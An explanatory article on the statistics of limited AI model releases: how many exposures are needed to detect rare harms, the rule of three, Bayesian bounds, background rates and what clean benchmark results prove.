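# The statistics of detecting rare, severe AI harms in limited releases

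## What a limited release can be asked to reveal

In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access to an AI model, watches what happens, and widens access in steps if nothing goes badly wrong. This limits the damage while few people have the model and gives the developer time to find problems before everyone has it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends gradual release for both reasons. It adds that while the model runs only as a hosted service for a few chosen customers, the developer can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption. The developer loses that control if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak. The image generator Stable Diffusion began in 2022 as a hosted model, and its weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

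For language models the practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it worried about misuse of the larger versions and wanted findings from the smaller ones to guide its next steps. The releases of 2026 are staged by groups of users instead of by model size. OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 series in June with "a small group of trusted partners" at the US government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. The wider release came in early July, and by the end of that month OpenAI said all its models together had more than a billion active users (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion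 active users*, 2026). Google is taking a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon. Schenck (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, that a very limited group of testers had the model and that paying subscribers would get it once Google considered it robust enough. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers before the rest of its approved security users, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

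*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) gives a simple version of the decision rule, which is to release the larger model only if nobody has observed meaningful misuse of the smaller one. The rule treats the absence of observed misuse in a small group as evidence about a much larger one. That evidence is sometimes good, but a model can behave safely throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Some of the experts whose views appear in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) had the same worry about scale, and at least one warned that a release stage could give false assurance if it misses a major risk.

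### An invented case and its vocabulary

Suppose a developer gives a hypothetical assistant to 10,000 users for a month and then, if the month goes well, to a service with 1.2 billion weekly users. The larger number is realistic, since OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) claims a user base of that size. The 10,000 are the cohort, meaning the users who have access during one stage, and the full service is 120,000 times as large.

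An exposure is one chance for the harm to occur. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, borrowed from epidemiology. The harm rate, p, is the probability that one exposure leads to the harm. It needs a stated unit of exposure, which could be a user, a conversation, a single response or a task the model carries out as an agent. For now the unit is one user over one month. A clean result is a test or stage in which nobody observed the harm. Detection power is the probability of observing a harm during a stage if the harm exists at a given rate.

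### Two formulas

Suppose that every user faces the same harm rate p and that users are independent, meaning that a harm to one doesn't change the probability of a harm to another. The number of harms among n users follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k harms is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k users out of n. Most reasoning about staged release uses only two consequences of this distribution.

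The expected number of harms, the average over many imagined repetitions of the same month, is np. The probability of at least one harm takes one more step. A single user gets through the month unharmed with probability 1 − p, so all n of them do with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For rare harms there is a handier version. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small, so (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), and the chance of at least one harm is about

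1 − e^(−np).

This is the Poisson approximation. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected number of events, here np. Setting k to zero gives e^(−np). The approximation is poor for common events. For example, it gives a 63% chance of at least one head in two coin tosses, when the correct figure is 75%. At the rates in the table below, however, it agrees with the exact formula to three significant figures.

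| Harm rate per user | Expected harms among 10,000 users | Chance of at least one among 10,000 | Expected harms among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 1,200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 120 |

If the harm rate is one in a thousand, at least one harm will almost certainly occur in the cohort during the month. At one in a hundred thousand, the month has a 90% chance of passing without harm, and 12,000 people are harmed after the full release. The rate in the bottom row is the most worrying, because it leads to 120 harms after the full release, a disaster if each is a death, yet gives the developer a 99.9% chance of a harmless month. A harmless month is therefore almost no evidence that the model lacks this defect. It is evidence against higher rates, since by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the rate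 after a month with no harms is about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 for this cohort.

Real users do not all face the same rate of harm, but the variation matters little when the rates are small. Jones and colleagues use the general formula 1 − ∏(1 − p_i) for the chance of at least one harm, where p_i is the probability of harm at exposure i and ∏ means multiplying over all exposures. When every p_i is small, this is about 1 − e^(−Σp_i), so only the sum of the rates matters. If half the cohort faces no risk and the other half faces twice the average, the chance of at least one harm hardly changes. Extrapolating from the cohort to the full service does, however, require the same mix of exposures in both. Jones and colleagues explicitly make that assumption for their test and deployment queries, and the last column of the table also depends on it.

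### Why the unit matters

If each of the 10,000 users has ten conversations, the month produces 100,000 conversations. Where the risk comes from determines whether the developer can put n = 100,000 into the formula and claim a test ten times as strong.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful on average, so a month of 100,000 conversations should contain ten harmful ones. Language models usually produce text by random draws. If the harm depends only on those draws, each conversation is an independent trial, and the chance of a month without harm is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000.

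Suppose instead that the harm depends on the user. One user in 10,000 takes an unusual medicine that the assistant always gets wrong, asks about it every time, and receives dangerous advice in all ten conversations. The average is still one harmful conversation in 10,000, and the expected number is still ten, but the harmful conversations now come in blocks of ten, one block for each affected user. The chance that the cohort contains no such user is e^(−1), or 37%, so a harmless month is no longer very unlikely. Nine of each user's ten conversations add nothing to the test, because any one of them would show whether that user is affected. In an intermediate case, where one user in 5,000 has the problem and gets bad advice half the time, the chance of a harmless month is 14%.

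100,000 conversations may not be 100,000 independent trials. If the danger lies in how an organisation connects the model to its own systems, a preview with 20 partners has a sample size of at most 20, however many employees use the model.

Mengesha and colleagues deal with this by having the analyst fill in a template: among these subjects who meet this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per period? The analyst must state whether the subjects are people, conversations, pieces of content or whole deployments. For the assistant, one such question would be how many users in the cohort who ask about medicine doses receive a dangerous answer in a month.

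Counting only the opportunities for a harm to occur can make n much smaller. In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues use OpenAI's October 2025 figure that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the cohort of 10,000 resembles that population, it contains about 15 such users in any week. For a harm that can only occur in those conversations, the weekly test therefore has about 15 exposures rather than 10,000. If the assistant fails one in a hundred of these users, the cohort has a 14% chance of producing at least one failure in a week, while the full service, with 1.8 million such users a week, would produce about 18,000.

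### Accidents, misuse and shared flaws

The analysis so far has treated harm as something that happens to users one at a time. This fits accidents in which the user is the one harmed, such as when an assistant misstates a dose or an agent deletes the wrong folder. Each user adds a separate small chance of harm, so a hundred times as many users means about a hundred times as many harms, and the two formulas apply unchanged once the unit is right.

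Misuse is different because it is a deliberate choice rather than a small random risk. If a user wants help breaking into a hospital's network, the victims are outside the cohort, so a cohort size of 10,000 doesn't limit the damage, and np might count the attacks but not the people they hurt. Bad actors can also choose when to act. Experts quoted in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* noted that they could wait for full deployment, in which case a harmless first stage provides little evidence about them. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their own method has trouble with misuse because it assumes that risk builds up passively with recorded use. Of their three worked cases of intentional harm, they could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they could classify fraud with cloned voices only by using a count of exposed people that they call rather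 weak. The relevant number for misuse is the malicious-user share (q), the fraction of a cohort both willing and able to cause severe harm with the model. A developer who admits only vetted partners has deliberately made q lower in the cohort than it will be later.

A shared flaw is a defect in every copy of the model that stays hidden until a rare condition triggers it, so all the copies can fail together. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous instructions whenever a certain kind of emergency is in the news, and that such an emergency begins on any given day with probability 1 in 1,000. A 30-day release gives the emergency only 30 chances to arise. The probability that it does is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%, so the release ends without harm about 97% of the time. Increasing the number of users from 10,000 to ten million would not change that probability. A developer who counts user-days would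 treat 10,000 users over 30 days as 300,000 exposures, expect 300 harms, and wrongly conclude from the formula that a month without harm is practically impossible. Over a year of full service, the probability of an emergency rises to 31%, and the harm then reaches every user who asks a question that triggers the flaw that day.

Some triggers reach users separately, such as an odd phrase that one person in a million happens to type. For these, the simple formula does give the chance that the flaw appears at least once in the cohort, but it doesn't account for what happens afterwards. Jones and colleagues measure a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model produces a given harmful output when it answers that query once, and they separate queries that fail occasionally from those that fail routinely. An overall rate of one in a million could mean that every query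 fails one time in a million, or that one query in a million fails every time. The two are equally likely to produce a harm in a single pass through the traffic. But whoever stumbles on a query that fails every time can repeat it and pass it on, which turns a shared flaw into a means of misuse.

Some harms have no rate per exposure. Mengesha and colleagues list systemic disruptions alongside malfunctions and malicious use. A disruption that appears only when a large part of society relies on the same model will not occur, even on a small scale, in a release to 10,000 users.

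### Harm that happens and harm that somebody notices

The formulas count harms that occur, but a clean result means only that people observed none, and many may have gone unnoticed. A user who follows a wrong dose and falls ill may never connect the illness with the assistant. A hospital that has no account with the developer may not know that a language model played any part in its network going down. Mengesha and colleagues warn against reading missing data as absence of harm, because the number of recorded incidents depends on how often people notice and report them, as well as on the number of exposures and how dangerous each one was.

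In their self-harm study, they estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. After removing duplicates and general commentary from an incident database that the OECD compiles from news reports, they found one individual harm in 2024 and four in 2025. The news reports concern deaths and injuries, while the estimate counts bad responses, many of which may have had no further consequence. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI's figures hold for other companies' chatbots. Even if the estimate is reduced generously to allow for both problems, hardly any of these conversations led to a public report.

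A developer who can read the cohort's conversations is better able to detect harms than someone who relies on newspapers, but can still miss some. The detection power of a stage equals 1 − (1 − p)^n only if the developer catches every harm that occurs. Otherwise the power is lower by an amount that depends on the monitoring sensitivity (s), the probability that somebody notices and records a harm once it has happened.

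## The rule of three and what zero observed harms proves

Suppose the developer's monitoring catches every harm, and the month with 10,000 users ends without one. The observed rate is 0 in 10,000, but the true rate could be higher. The usual margin of error, about two standard errors on either side of the observed rate, can't show how much higher, because the standard error also comes out as zero when there are no events. Clinical researchers had the same difficulty, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that they commonly reported no interval when they had seen no adverse events. The developer can instead ask how high the true rate could be before a month without harm would be surprising.

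### Deriving the rule

All n users get through the month unharmed with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. By convention, statisticians draw the line where this probability reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 2.996/n,

which rounds to 3/n. For the cohort of 10,000, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or one user in 3,333. At that rate the full service would harm 360,000 of its 1.2 billion users.

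Taking the nth root instead of logarithms gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general form, 1 − α^(1/n), for a confidence level of 1 − α. The matching approximation is −ln(α)/n. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01, so −ln(α) is 4.61 instead of about 3, and the bound for the cohort rises to about 1 in 2,170.

Some sources use 3.69 instead of 3 and still call the result a 95% limit, because they calculate a two-sided interval. This allows a 2.5% error at each end, so the upper end solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025. Bland's *Detecting a single event* tabulates such limits, and the software company GraphPad also uses them. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval has 97.5% confidence when there are no events, because a rate can't be below zero and the only possible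 error is at the upper end. GraphPad keeps the convention for consistency with results that include some events. The two versions are easy to confuse. For example, *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* describes the one-sided bound 3/n as two-sided.

| Clean exposures (n) | Rule of three (3/n) | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Upper end of exact two-sided 95% interval |
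|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 31% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 17% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02995% | 0.0369% |

The rule of three always gives a bound above the exact one-sided bound, by 16% at n = 10, 5% at n = 30 and a negligible amount for the cohort. In a letter about *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound from n = 3 upwards (Browne and Eddings, 2002). He also misstated the exact formula, writing 0.95 instead of 0.05, and was corrected. For 10,000 users, the misstated formula would give a bound of 1 in 195,000, about 58 times too low.

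### Origins in medicine

The rule's origin is unknown. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, but later authors usually credit Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in 1983. One of their examples is a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The clean record therefore couldn't show that the new agent was safer, or even that it was nearly as safe.

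Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) brought the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some surgeons claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications. They collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call the keyhole method the best choice for appendix operations based on single studies like these.

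Jovanovic and Levy derived Bayesian versions of the rule of three in *A Look at the Rule of Three* (1997). In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen showed that the rule approximates the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard exact method, and that no other popular non-Bayesian method leads to it.

Drug-safety specialists now use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and apply it to subgroups of patients. Subgroups are just as important for the assistant. Even if it handles all of the cohort's 15 or so suicidal users well in a given week, the exact upper bound on its failure rate with such users is 18%, far above the bound of 3 in 10,000 for the whole cohort.

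The rule is also of little use for harms that occur without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the study included a comparison group because about 16 such patients were expected to have liver problems anyway. A developer who tracks self-harm among users would need a comparison group too, since some users would harm themselves even without the assistant.

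### Why the bound is not an estimate

Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the "maximum risk". The name is unfortunate because the true rate can be higher, and a clean result gives no reason to think it is anywhere near 3/n. A rate of 1 in 3,333 would produce a clean month only 5% of the time, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 would do so 90% of the time. The rate that fits the data best is zero. Razzaghi describes a compromise that Bailey proposed in 1997 and explosives testers use. It takes the rate that would produce a clean result 50% of the time instead of 5%, which is about 0.69/n, or 1 in 14,400 for the cohort.

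Drug regulatory guidance recommends using 3/n, an upper bound, to assign a frequency to a side effect that doctors reported only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that treating the bound as an estimate in this way can make some side effects look more common than they are.

Tuyl and colleagues describe a related error: treating three as a limit on the number of events in a second experiment of the same size. Three is a limit on the average number of events, and chance can push the actual count higher.

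The bound also has the same unit as the data. Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* that 200 pages without a typo and 200 sentences without a typo both give a bound of 1.5%, but one is a rate per page and the other a rate per sentence. Even if the cohort's 100,000 conversations were all independent, counting them instead of users would give a bound of 3 in 100,000 per conversation, which is still about 3 in 10,000 for a user who has ten conversations.

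### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives this definition, which is from Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s. Because the percentage describes the procedure, a month with no observed harms and an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 does not mean there is a 95% probability that the harm rate is below that bound. A particular interval either contains the true rate or doesn't, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, and assigning a probability to that interval requires further assumptions about which rates were plausible beforehand.

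The rule of three's 95% confidence level can differ greatly from the probability that a particular model's harm rate is below the bound. Imagine 1,000 models that each go through a month with 10,000 users, so that a clean month, one with no observed harms, gives a bound of 3 in 10,000. Ten models are harmless, and the other 990 have a harm rate of 4 in 10,000. A model with that rate has a clean month 1.8% of the time, so about 18 of the 990 have one, along with the ten harmless models. The rule has worked as it should, because its bound was too low for only 18 of the 1,000 models, which is within the 5% error it allows. But those 18 make up 64% of the 28 models with clean months, so a developer who sees a clean month has only a 36% chance that its model is below the bound. If 990 models were harmless and ten were not, that chance would be over 99.9%, and the developer can't determine from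 a clean month alone which of the two cases applies.

Even people with statistical training often get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group. Participants often read confidence intervals as probability statements about the true value. GraphPad's explanation of the 97.5% makes the same mistake by giving a 2.5% chance that the true proportion is above the limit.

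Eddings's letter points to a more careful reading, which compares how probable the data are under each possible harm rate. A month with no observed harms is about 20 times less probable if the harm rate is 3 in 10,000 than if it is zero, and even less probable at higher rates. This comparison doesn't depend on what anyone believed before the month began.

The rule also assumes that the developer has named the harm and fixed n in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a different bound for failures that nobody has yet thought of. This bound remains valid even if the developer checks it repeatedly and stops testing when it looks low enough.

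### Bayesian answers

To calculate the probability that the harm rate is below some value, the developer needs a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the month began. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution.

The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean exposures, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the probability that the rate is below x is 1 − (1 − x)^(n + 1). Setting this to 0.95 gives the equation that began the derivation, with n + 1 in place of n. The 95% bound is therefore about 3/(n + 1), as Jovanovic and Levy found. A developer who accepts this prior can say that the harm rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, so the misreading makes almost no difference to the number.

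The posterior mean is 1/(n + 2). This is the zero-event case of Laplace's rule of succession, (events + 1)/(n + 2), which Agresti traces to 1774. For the cohort, the mean is 1 in 10,002, or about 120,000 people in the full service.

However, a uniform prior gives an even chance that the assistant harms more than half its users, and no developer who believed that would release it. Agresti also recounts R. A. Fisher's objection that a prior uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. If the developer treats every order of magnitude between one in a billion and one as equally likely for the harm rate, the same month with no observed harms gives a 95% bound of about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 3,339.

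The Jeffreys prior avoids Fisher's objection because it is constructed to give consistent answers on any scale. Both it and the uniform prior are beta distributions: the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) and the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5). Starting from Beta(a, b) is roughly like having already seen a harms and b exposures without harm, so n more exposures without harm change it to Beta(a, b + n). Because the Jeffreys prior starts with half a harm instead of the uniform prior's one, its 95% bound is lower, at about 1.92/n, or 1 in 5,207 for the cohort.

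Tuyl and colleagues prefer the uniform prior among these supposedly neutral options. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reject all of them. They argue that these priors give conflicting answers when the data contain no events, so the analyst should base the prior on existing knowledge.

They return to the contrast agent and suppose that an analyst, before seeing any data, expects the new agent to have the old agent's risk of 0.15% and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits these judgments. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper bound to 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three. When they keep the prior average fixed and vary the prior's weight from 1 patient to 5,000, the bound never rises above 0.4%.

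The argument for using existing knowledge is sound, but this example shows how a prior can hide a strong assumption. Beta(0.042, 27.96) puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million, although the old agent's risk was 1,500 in a million. An analyst could easily agree with both starting judgments and still find that absurd. The clean record then lowers the average to one-seventh of the old agent's risk, even though the old agent would have matched that record 78% of the time. A developer who builds a prior from earlier models should look at its whole shape as well as its average and upper limit.

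### When pessimistic bounds mislead

The rule of three can make a serious problem look less likely, although developers may prefer it because it seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues show this with the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. One baby in 250,000 has the disorder. If the false-positive rate is at its upper bound of 3/13,000, the probability that Casey has the disorder is only about 2%. With an informative prior, Winkler and colleagues get an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which raises the probability to about 5%. The same could happen with an automatic misuse detector that has never raised a false alarm, if the developer uses the upper bound on its false-alarm rate to decide how seriously to take its first alert.

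Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that combining several bounds also makes an estimate more pessimistic. Suppose the developer watches for ten kinds of harm and sees none of them among 10,000 users. Adding up ten separate bounds gives 30 in 10,000, but applying the rule once to all ten kinds together gives 3 in 10,000. Multiplying bounds has a similar problem. If a harm requires both a bad answer and a failed safety filter, and both have clean test records, multiplying the two bounds means assuming rates that would produce both clean records only once in 400 tries.

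Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate of an event's probability after n trials with no events, and the ordinary proportion when there are some. The formula approximates a method from *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011) that chooses the estimate with the smallest maximum expected error. In one of their examples, a hospital changes its treatment of sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, while 2/(5n) gives 0.8%. The national rate is 1%, so they take the lower estimate as a sign that the change reduced the risk.

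That conclusion is too generous. If the change had done nothing, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of seeing no preventable deaths among 50 patients. In general, 2/(5n) falls below an old rate once n is large enough that an unimproved procedure would have about a two-in-three chance of a clean record. The formula avoids the build-up of pessimism and may be useful as an input to a larger calculation, but people who relied on it to make release decisions would often mistake a lucky result for evidence of safety.

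### The answers side by side

The table applies each method to a month with 10,000 users and no observed harms. The last row uses Jovanovic and Levy's formula for a Beta(1, b) prior, 3/(n + b), with an invented b of 90,000.

| Method | Type of answer | Harm rate per user | People harmed among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% bound (4.61/n) | Upper bound | 1 in 2,172 | 552,000 |
| Two-sided 95% interval (3.69/n) | Upper bound | 1 in 2,711 | 443,000 |
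| Rule of three (3/n) | Upper bound | 1 in 3,333 | 360,000 |
| Uniform prior, 95% bound | Upper bound | 1 in 3,339 | 359,000 |
| Jeffreys prior, 95% bound | Upper bound | 1 in 5,207 | 230,000 |
| Rule of succession (uniform prior) | Average | 1 in 10,002 | 120,000 |
| Jeffreys prior, average | Average | 1 in 20,002 | 60,000 |
| Quigley and colleagues, 2/(5n) | Single estimate | 1 in 25,000 | 48,000 |
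| Informative prior, Beta(1, 90,000) | Upper bound | About 1 in 33,000 | 36,000 |

The first five rows differ by a factor of about 2.4, which matters only if the developer's limit falls between their values. With a limit of 1 in 5,000, for example, the assistant passes under the Jeffreys prior and fails under the uniform one. The choice of method matters more in a small preview. For 20 partners with no observed harm, the rule of three gives 15%, the Jeffreys prior about 9% and 2/(5n) 2%.

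A developer needs a bound to promise that the harm rate is below some limit, and an average to compare expected harms and benefits. Using one in place of the other changes the answer by a factor of three under the uniform prior and nearly four under the Jeffreys prior.

The informative prior can change the result the most, because b can be as large as the developer's confidence allows. With b = 90,000, nine-tenths of the evidence comes from the prior. If the harm is a death and the developer will accept no more than 120 among 1.2 billion users, the rate can't exceed 1 in 10 million. Reaching that bound after a month with no observed deaths would take a b of about 30 million, and the 10,000 real users would then supply only about 1/3,000 of the evidence.

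## How many exposures it takes to see a rare harm

A developer planning a stage can turn the rule of three round. It chooses a harm rate that it would not want to miss and asks how many exposures would probably reveal it. The equation is still (1 − p)^n = 0.05, now solved for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, the developer needs about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, three times the cohort in the invented case. With 1/p users, here 10,000, the expected number of harms is one, but the developer would still see none 37% of the time.

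A single harm may not be enough to act on, since one report can be a hoax or a coincidence. It also leaves the rate very uncertain. One harm among 10,000 users gives a two-sided 95% interval from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800, a range of more than 200-fold. Three harms narrow the range to about 14-fold. Seeing at least three with 95% probability takes about 6.3/p exposures, where p is the probability of harm per exposure. This is because the Poisson probability of seeing two or fewer is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2), where λ is the expected number of harms, and it falls to 5% when λ is 6.3.

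### When the harm also happens without the model

These formulas count a single case of harm as a detection. That works when an agent wipes a hospital's records, because hardly anything else would cause that. But self-harm and psychosis also occur without the model, so the developer has to detect an excess over the background rate, b.

Suppose the developer knows b exactly. Among n users it expects nb cases, with a standard deviation of √(nb). A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm if the count exceeds nb + 1.645√(nb). If the model doubles the rate, the expected count becomes 2nb, with a standard deviation of √(2nb). For the alarm to go off 80% of the time, the new expected count must be 0.842 of these larger standard deviations above the threshold:

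2nb = nb + 1.645√(nb) + 0.842√(2nb).

Dividing by √(nb) gives √(nb) ≈ 2.84, so nb ≈ 8 and n ≈ 8/b. The developer has to wait until it would expect eight cases anyway, and then look for about sixteen. The normal approximation used here slightly understates the required n when counts are this small. An exact Poisson calculation gives 73% power at n = 8/b, and reaching 80% takes about 9/b exposures.

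Smaller increases take many more exposures to detect, about 640/b for a 10% rise. Yet a 10% rise in a common harm can hurt more people than a doubling of a rare one.

If the developer doesn't know b, it has to measure the rate in a comparison group without the model. With two groups of equal size, each needs about 18.5/b people, or 37/b in total. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends such a group for studies of whether a model makes people more capable of causing harm. It also recommends at least 95% power instead of the usual 80%, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. This roughly doubles 8/b to 16/b.

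| Rate (p or b) | One harm, 95% chance (3/p) | Three harms, 95% chance (6.3/p) | Doubling of a known background rate (8/b) | Doubling, with an equal comparison group (37/b in total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 630 | 800 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,300 | 8,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63,000 | 80,000 | 370,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 630,000 | 800,000 | 3.7 million |
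| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6.3 million | 8 million | 37 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 63 million | 80 million | 370 million |

By these standards, the cohort of 10,000 can reveal one case of a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 3,333, three cases at a rate of about 1 in 1,590, or the doubling of a known background rate of 1 in 1,250.

### What a cohort of 10,000 would contain anyway

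OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the 0.15% figure for users with signs of suicidal planning, also estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the cohort resembles those users, in any week it contains about 7 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 15 with signs of suicidal planning, and some people belong to both groups.

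Finding these people doesn't tell a developer whether its model caused their illness. OpenAI points out that emotional distress and symptoms of mental illness occur in every society. The seven might have been just as ill without the assistant, or people who are becoming ill might be more likely to talk to a chatbot. The estimates also describe the users' state, not the quality of the answers they got.

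Suppose the developer treats OpenAI's rates as the known background and looks for an excess. If 7 cases are expected, a test at the 5% significance level raises an alarm at 13 or more, and it would detect a doubling caused by the assistant 64% of the time. If 15 are expected, the threshold is 23, and the test would detect a doubling 92% of the time. So a cohort of 10,000 is about the right size for harms this common.

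The weak point is the assumption that the background rate is known. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. If the true background rate for psychosis or mania were 0.14%, a harmless assistant would appear to have doubled the rate. Automatic detection makes the problem worse because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a system that finds most of the rare cases also flags many healthy people. A detector that catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 6 real cases and 100 false ones in the cohort. Doubling the real cases would raise the total from 106 to 112, an increase too small to distinguish from ordinary week-to-week variation.

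A comparison group corrects for much of the detector's error, because the detector makes the same mistakes in both groups. The developer could randomly assign users to the new assistant or the old one to see whether the new one is more harmful. Finding out whether both are harmful would require a group of people with no chatbot.

OpenAI also avoids the shortage of cases by testing its models on conversations it chose for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. At a failure rate of 8%, 36 conversations are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. However, OpenAI warns that these error rates are not representative of ordinary use.

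### How much a clean result should change a developer's mind

Developers can use the sample-size formulas to work out whether a test is likely to reveal a harm. Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result should change the developer's beliefs in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The preprint is mainly about benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts that developers put to a model before release, so the unit of exposure is one prompt.

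Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the model is unsafe, with harm rate p, or it is acceptable, with a lower rate, which in most of the examples is p/2. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result from the unsafe model divided by its probability from the acceptable one:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

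AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable one has a rate of 1 in 2,000, a clean run on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A developer who started with a 50% probability that the model was unsafe would lower it to 44%. For the cohort of 10,000 users, with rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the ratio is 0.95 and the probability falls from 50% to 49%.

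Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed for any chosen ratio. Kaur's results are:

| Effect of a clean result | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
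| Would occur less than 5% of the time if the model were unsafe | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

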